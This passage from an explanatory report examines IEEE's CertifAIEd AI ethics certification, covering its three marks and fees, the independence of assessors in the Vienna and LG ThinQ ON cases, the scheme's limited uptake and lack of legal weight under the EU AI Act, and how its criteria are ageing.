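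It is unclear whether the certificate is still valid. IEEE was still using Vienna as its showcase in 2026, but it gave no renewal date and did not indicate whether the classifier was still running. Language-processing software has improved greatly since 2021, so Wien Energie may well have replaced it. The certificate for Digicust's product includes a version number, which suggests that IEEE certifies a particular release and not later ones. Anyone who wants to rely on a certificate can look up the product in the registry that IEEE links to, then ask the supplier which version IEEE certified and what has changed since.

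Vienna was the first city to earn the mark, but it has not made it part of the rules for its own administration. Its AI strategy, in force since October 2024, contains no reference to IEEE or CertifAIEd, though it has a whole chapter on Digital Humanism (City of Vienna, 2024). The city instead classifies AI systems by the risk levels of the EU's AI Act and requires its departments to record every AI application in a central register. For minimal-risk systems, it relies on standards and voluntary commitments, and one might have expected these to include a voluntary ethics mark. The strategy applies to municipal departments, so Wiener Stadtwerke may still use the scheme.

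## Judging a certificate: assessors, marks, uptake and legal weight

Wiener Stadtwerke earned its certificate through a full assessment, but a supplier can now use the CertifAIEd name without one. IEEE uses the name for a credential for individuals, a logo for products that a licensed assessor has reviewed, and full product certification. A buyer who sees the name in a sales presentation should first find out which of the three it refers to.

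### Three marks with one name

| Mark | What it covers | What it takes | Fees in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional credential | A person | A year's experience of AI at work, a course and an exam | Exam $499 for IEEE members, $649 for others; self-study course $699 or $799 |
| "Assessed with" logo | A product | A basic review by a licensed assessor | Assessor's licence $999 a year; registry listing $499 a year |
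| Product certification | A product | An assessment, then a separate review | Depends on size and scope; $2,999 to upgrade from "Assessed with", less the listing fee |

IEEE offers the professional credential to insurance underwriters, lawyers, human resources staff and legislators as well as developers. Someone who studies alone pays $1,198 as a member or $1,448 as a non-member, plus $299 each time they repeat the exam. Training partners set their own prices for live courses. The credential does not cover products, so a supplier with certified employees may never have had its software assessed.

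The "Assessed with" logo is easier to misread because it concerns a product. To use it, an assessor must pass the professional course and a practical course on conducting assessments, then apply for a licence. The assessor reviews the product and submits the result to a registry on the company's behalf. IEEE calls this a "basic review" and states that such assessments "do not meet the requirements" for certification. The six steps it lists don't include a minimum score or a check by IEEE of the assessor's work. The logo therefore shows that a trained person has examined the product, but doesn't show what they concluded.

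IEEE advertises that the logo "proves company dedication to ethical AI", but a basic review is limited evidence of that. IEEE's overview page also calls it the "Assessed by" logo, which a customer could easily take to mean that IEEE did the assessment. The review may still be useful. A buyer should ask for the assessor's report, since a supplier with good findings has little reason to withhold it.

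A company can later upgrade to full certification for a single payment of $2,999, minus the $499 listing fee, which leaves $2,500. The fixed price is puzzling, because other applicants pay according to the product's size and scope. At $150 an hour, $2,500 would pay for less than 17 hours of an expert's time, and Wiener Stadtwerke's case for a simple email sorter was 150 pages long. The fee may cover only IEEE's part of the work, so an applicant should ask what the assessor will charge on top.

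### Who did the assessing

Prospective lead assessors start with the professional credential, which requires only a year of using AI at work and no experience building or auditing AI systems. The course takes three and a half days, and the practical course follows.

In *AI Certification* (2021), Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues reviewed seven certification programmes and proposals. They thought a two-day course that Queen's University in Canada was planning with IEEE was too short for much substantive learning. The CertifAIEd course is a day and a half longer. It can probably teach an experienced auditor IEEE's method, but it can't turn a newcomer into an auditor. A buyer should therefore ask about the assessor's earlier career and whether it included work on products like the one being assessed.

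In late November 2026, IEEE's public register of certified professionals listed about 240 people. Only 19 were marked as having one of the three further qualifications it records (master skills, lead assessor and licensed assessor). Most have only the basic credential, so being listed does not show that someone is qualified to lead an assessment.

An assessor's independence matters as well as its competence, as a case from South Korea shows. In September 2025, LG Electronics earned a CertifAIEd certificate for LG ThinQ ON, a home hub that controls household appliances and uses generative AI to converse with residents. The assessor was LG AI Research, which belongs to the same corporate group. When IEEE authorised it as an assessor a year earlier, LG AI Research announced that it would give priority to products from LG affiliates and global partners.

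LG AI Research and LG Electronics have the same parent and also work together on AI ethics. According to LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026), its ethics office manages the bodies through which LG companies cooperate on AI ethics. LG Electronics adapts the group's ethics principles for its own products and works closely with LG AI Research to develop its policies. A main finding of the assessment was that LG Electronics had a mandatory "Responsible AI Policy", so LG AI Research was to some extent judging arrangements it had helped to shape.

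IEEE answers this concern with a separate review after every assessment. LG AI Research says that IEEE SA carried out a three-stage independent verification for ThinQ ON. IEEE also stresses its "independent multi-stage review process" in *LG AI Research’s 2025 Ethical Priorities*. Neither account describes the stages. A reviewer with no stake in LG can reject a weak argument or send back thin evidence. But if the reviewer works only from the assessor's file, problems that the assessor overlooked or left out will probably stay hidden. Cihon and colleagues recommend that independent assessors gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. A buyer of a product like ThinQ ON could ask whether anyone outside the LG group had tested it.

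IEEE also has its own interests, because it writes the criteria, sells the training, licenses the assessors, issues the mark and charges fees. Cihon and colleagues saw a moral hazard in a similar Danish scheme, in which one organisation, funded by certification fees, would set the criteria, review applications and carry out audits. CertifAIEd is somewhat better designed because people outside IEEE do the assessing, but they still depend on IEEE for authorisation and on applicants for future work.

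Applicants pay for certification in most industries, and the common safeguard is accreditation, in which another body regularly checks the certifier. An official deciding whether to rely on CertifAIEd should ask IEEE whether any accreditation body supervises it.

### How many products have a certificate

There is no published total of certificates, although IEEE links to a registry where a buyer can check a supplier's claim. Public accounts identify at least three certificates, for the Viennese email classifier, the product from Digicust, and ThinQ ON. There may well be others, since a company doesn't have to publicise its certificate, but IEEE's own promotion suggests that there are not many. Five years after the award, Vienna is the only example on IEEE's European site. It is also the only use case in the OECD's catalogue entry for IEEE CertifAIEd. The OECD says it has not vetted or endorsed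 the tools in the catalogue, so a supplier shouldn't present the listing as a recommendation.

Claims that ThinQ ON was certified first are inconsistent. LG AI Research and IEEE both describe it as the first AI product to receive the certification, although IEEE certified the Viennese program in 2021. LG AI Research's *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust* more narrowly calls it the first private-sector product, after certifications "centered on governments". In its own section of the accountability report, LG Electronics claims only a first for home appliances.

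The hub is a more demanding case than the email sorter. It operates in people's homes around the clock, learns their habits, and went through all four criteria suites. LG AI Research has published a short list of findings:

| Suite | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Accountability | An ethics secretariat, a mandatory policy, and ethics procedures at every stage of planning and development |
| Privacy | LG's own security system, an assessment of the effects on personal data, and checks on data governance |
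| Transparency | A user manual that explains capabilities and limits; defences against adversarial attacks |
| Algorithmic bias | Optimisation for Korean and algorithms to prevent bias; plans to adapt the product to other regions |

There are no scores, and one finding is oddly placed, because defences against attack are worth having but don't make a product more transparent. The entry on bias matters most to a foreign buyer, because the bias suite calls for new local tests in each new setting, and LG had only plans for other regions when LG AI Research wrote its report. A retailer in Germany should ask for results from German-speaking households, including those with regional or foreign accents.

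LG AI Research goes much further, claiming that the certification shows LG has blocked ethical risks "in advance" and ensured safety "exceeding international standards". Nothing in the published findings supports this. A policy and a user manual can reduce the risk of a wrong or biased answer, but a generative system will still sometimes produce one.

The small number of known certificates weakens the commercial case for the mark, though it doesn't make the assessments any worse. In *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage*, IEEE promises faster sales, easier access to contracts and lower premiums for AI-related insurance. But it provides no sales figures, names no insurer, and again has only Vienna as a case study. A company that wants the certificate mainly for these benefits should ask its largest customers and its insurer whether it would matter to them.

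### What the mark counts for in law

IEEE describes CertifAIEd's relation to the EU's AI Act more strongly in some places than in others. Only the wording in its article on competitive advantage is safe to repeat in a tender. There, IEEE says it designed the scheme "with the intent to align with the principles" of the Act. On the overview page, it says the scheme "aligns with emerging requirements", including those of the Act, and on the product page it mentions "compliance with regulatory mandates".

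Suppliers would like a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities presume that a high-risk AI system meets the legal requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard that covers them. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the EU publishes the references in its Official Journal. The Commission can also adopt "common specifications", which have the same effect under Article 41. The CertifAIEd suites are neither harmonised standards nor common specifications. They are not IEEE standards either, although IEEE tells prospective customers that the mark proves compliance with "international ethical AI standards".

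A CertifAIEd certificate therefore gives no presumption of conformity and does not replace the conformity assessment and CE marking that high-risk systems need. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. A supplier who offers the certificate today as proof of compliance with those duties is overstating its legal weight.

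The work done for a certificate can still help a company comply with the Act. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight, and CertifAIEd covers all three. A company that has collected evidence on these will have less to do when the duties apply, but it will need to compare that evidence with the Act, article by article, to find what is missing. An official can ask for that comparison instead of the certificate.

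IEEE also advertises lower liability as a benefit of certification. A certificate might help a company show that it took reasonable care, but the file behind it could show the opposite if it records a problem the company never fixed. IEEE is careful about its own liability, telling readers of the accountability specification that they "must rely upon their own skill and judgment" in using it. Buyers would be wise to use their own judgment about the certificate too.

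### The scheme against its 2021 critics

IEEE had not finished ECPAIS when Cihon and colleagues reviewed it, and they declined to give a final verdict. Their framework is still useful for understanding the certificate's purpose. Sellers know far more about an AI system than buyers do, and a certificate is meant to reduce this information asymmetry.

Some of the hidden qualities, which the paper calls "credence attributes", show up only over many observations. Bias in a hiring tool, for example, can be detected by someone with thousands of results but not by one rejected applicant. Others, such as how thoroughly a developer tested the tool before selling it, are "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders can't observe at all. CertifAIEd is better suited to Potemkin attributes, because the assessor sees minutes, logs and design documents that a customer wouldn't. To judge bias, the assessor depends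 largely on figures from the organization seeking certification.

A certificate can fail in two ways. In "symbol-substance decoupling", it misdescribes the product, for example when the maker of a hiring tool gets a certificate for bias tests that it never properly ran. A stricter assessor can correct this. In "means-ends decoupling", the maker runs every required test, but the tests are too narrow to find the discrimination that the scheme was supposed to prevent. This failure calls for better criteria.

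The paper gives a fairly optimistic view of certification in general. Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices, and that companies with these practices performed better. These are correlations, so well-run companies may be more inclined to seek a certificate. The paper gives certificates for individuals low ratings for avoiding both failures, partly because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. For outside certification of AI systems, its rating for avoiding the first failure is "medium" in the text and "high" in the table.

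Cihon and colleagues set four conditions for ECPAIS to be effective. IEEE has met them unevenly.

They wanted IEEE either to create consumer demand or to require an audit, so that companies would change their practices rather than just display a logo. IEEE now requires an outside assessor and a second review for full certification, which comes close to an audit but relies heavily on documents. There is little sign of consumer demand. The "Assessed with" logo is a step backwards because a company can get it without the second review.

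They also asked for separate marks for transparency, accountability and bias, and for attention to a product's operating setting. Ethics profiling covers the setting quite well. But IEEE promotes a single mark, which Vienna earned with one suite and LG with four. Separate marks would have prevented much of the confusion about what Vienna's certificate covers, and IEEE could still introduce them cheaply.

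The third condition was expertise in certification, because the authors knew of no earlier IEEE programme for certifying whole systems. They expected another organisation to run ECPAIS, but IEEE kept control and trained people to do the assessments, with help from companies such as LG AI Research and TÜV SÜD. IEEE has clearly built some expertise, but the few public cases provide too little evidence to judge how good it is.

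Finally, the scheme needed enthusiastic participants. It seems to have found them among professionals, about 240 of whom are on the register, but apparently not among companies with products to certify. This could become a problem for the assessors too, because people who rarely assess products will find it hard to improve.

### How the criteria age

IEEE warns in the accountability specification that a certificate becomes "progressively less effective" unless updates keep pace with technology, law, culture and public expectations. Eventually it may "drift from contemporary realities". The warning applies to the criteria as much as to any one certificate.

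The public criteria date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot based on a large language model. In the accountability document, IEEE describes learning machines that "perform specific tasks", and some of the requirements assume a product of that kind. A company has to analyse and specify every intended mode of operation, along with the environments, users and contexts. That is feasible for a program that sorts emails into 15 categories, but much harder for a general-purpose model that people use for anything from tax questions to medical advice, and harder still for an agent that chooses its own steps and operates other software.

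Other parts should last longer. Cihon and colleagues advised certifiers to emphasise people and institutions because these change more slowly than the technology. CertifAIEd overdoes this with its organisation charts and minutes, but a company still needs to know who can stop a system and who answers complaints, whatever model it uses.

To keep the scheme current, IEEE had experts review the criteria in 2023 and 2024, and it offers holders of the professional credential short optional courses on particular industries, new technologies and regulations. The courses update assessors' knowledge but not the scheme's requirements. The certificate for ThinQ ON shows that IEEE is willing to apply the scheme to generative AI, but it is unclear from LG AI Research's published findings whether the assessors used revised criteria. IEEE recommends "regular recertification" but does not give an interval.

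A buyer of a product built on a general-purpose model should ask for the dates of both the certificate and the criteria. The buyer should also ask which model the product used when it was certified, since suppliers often replace the model within months.
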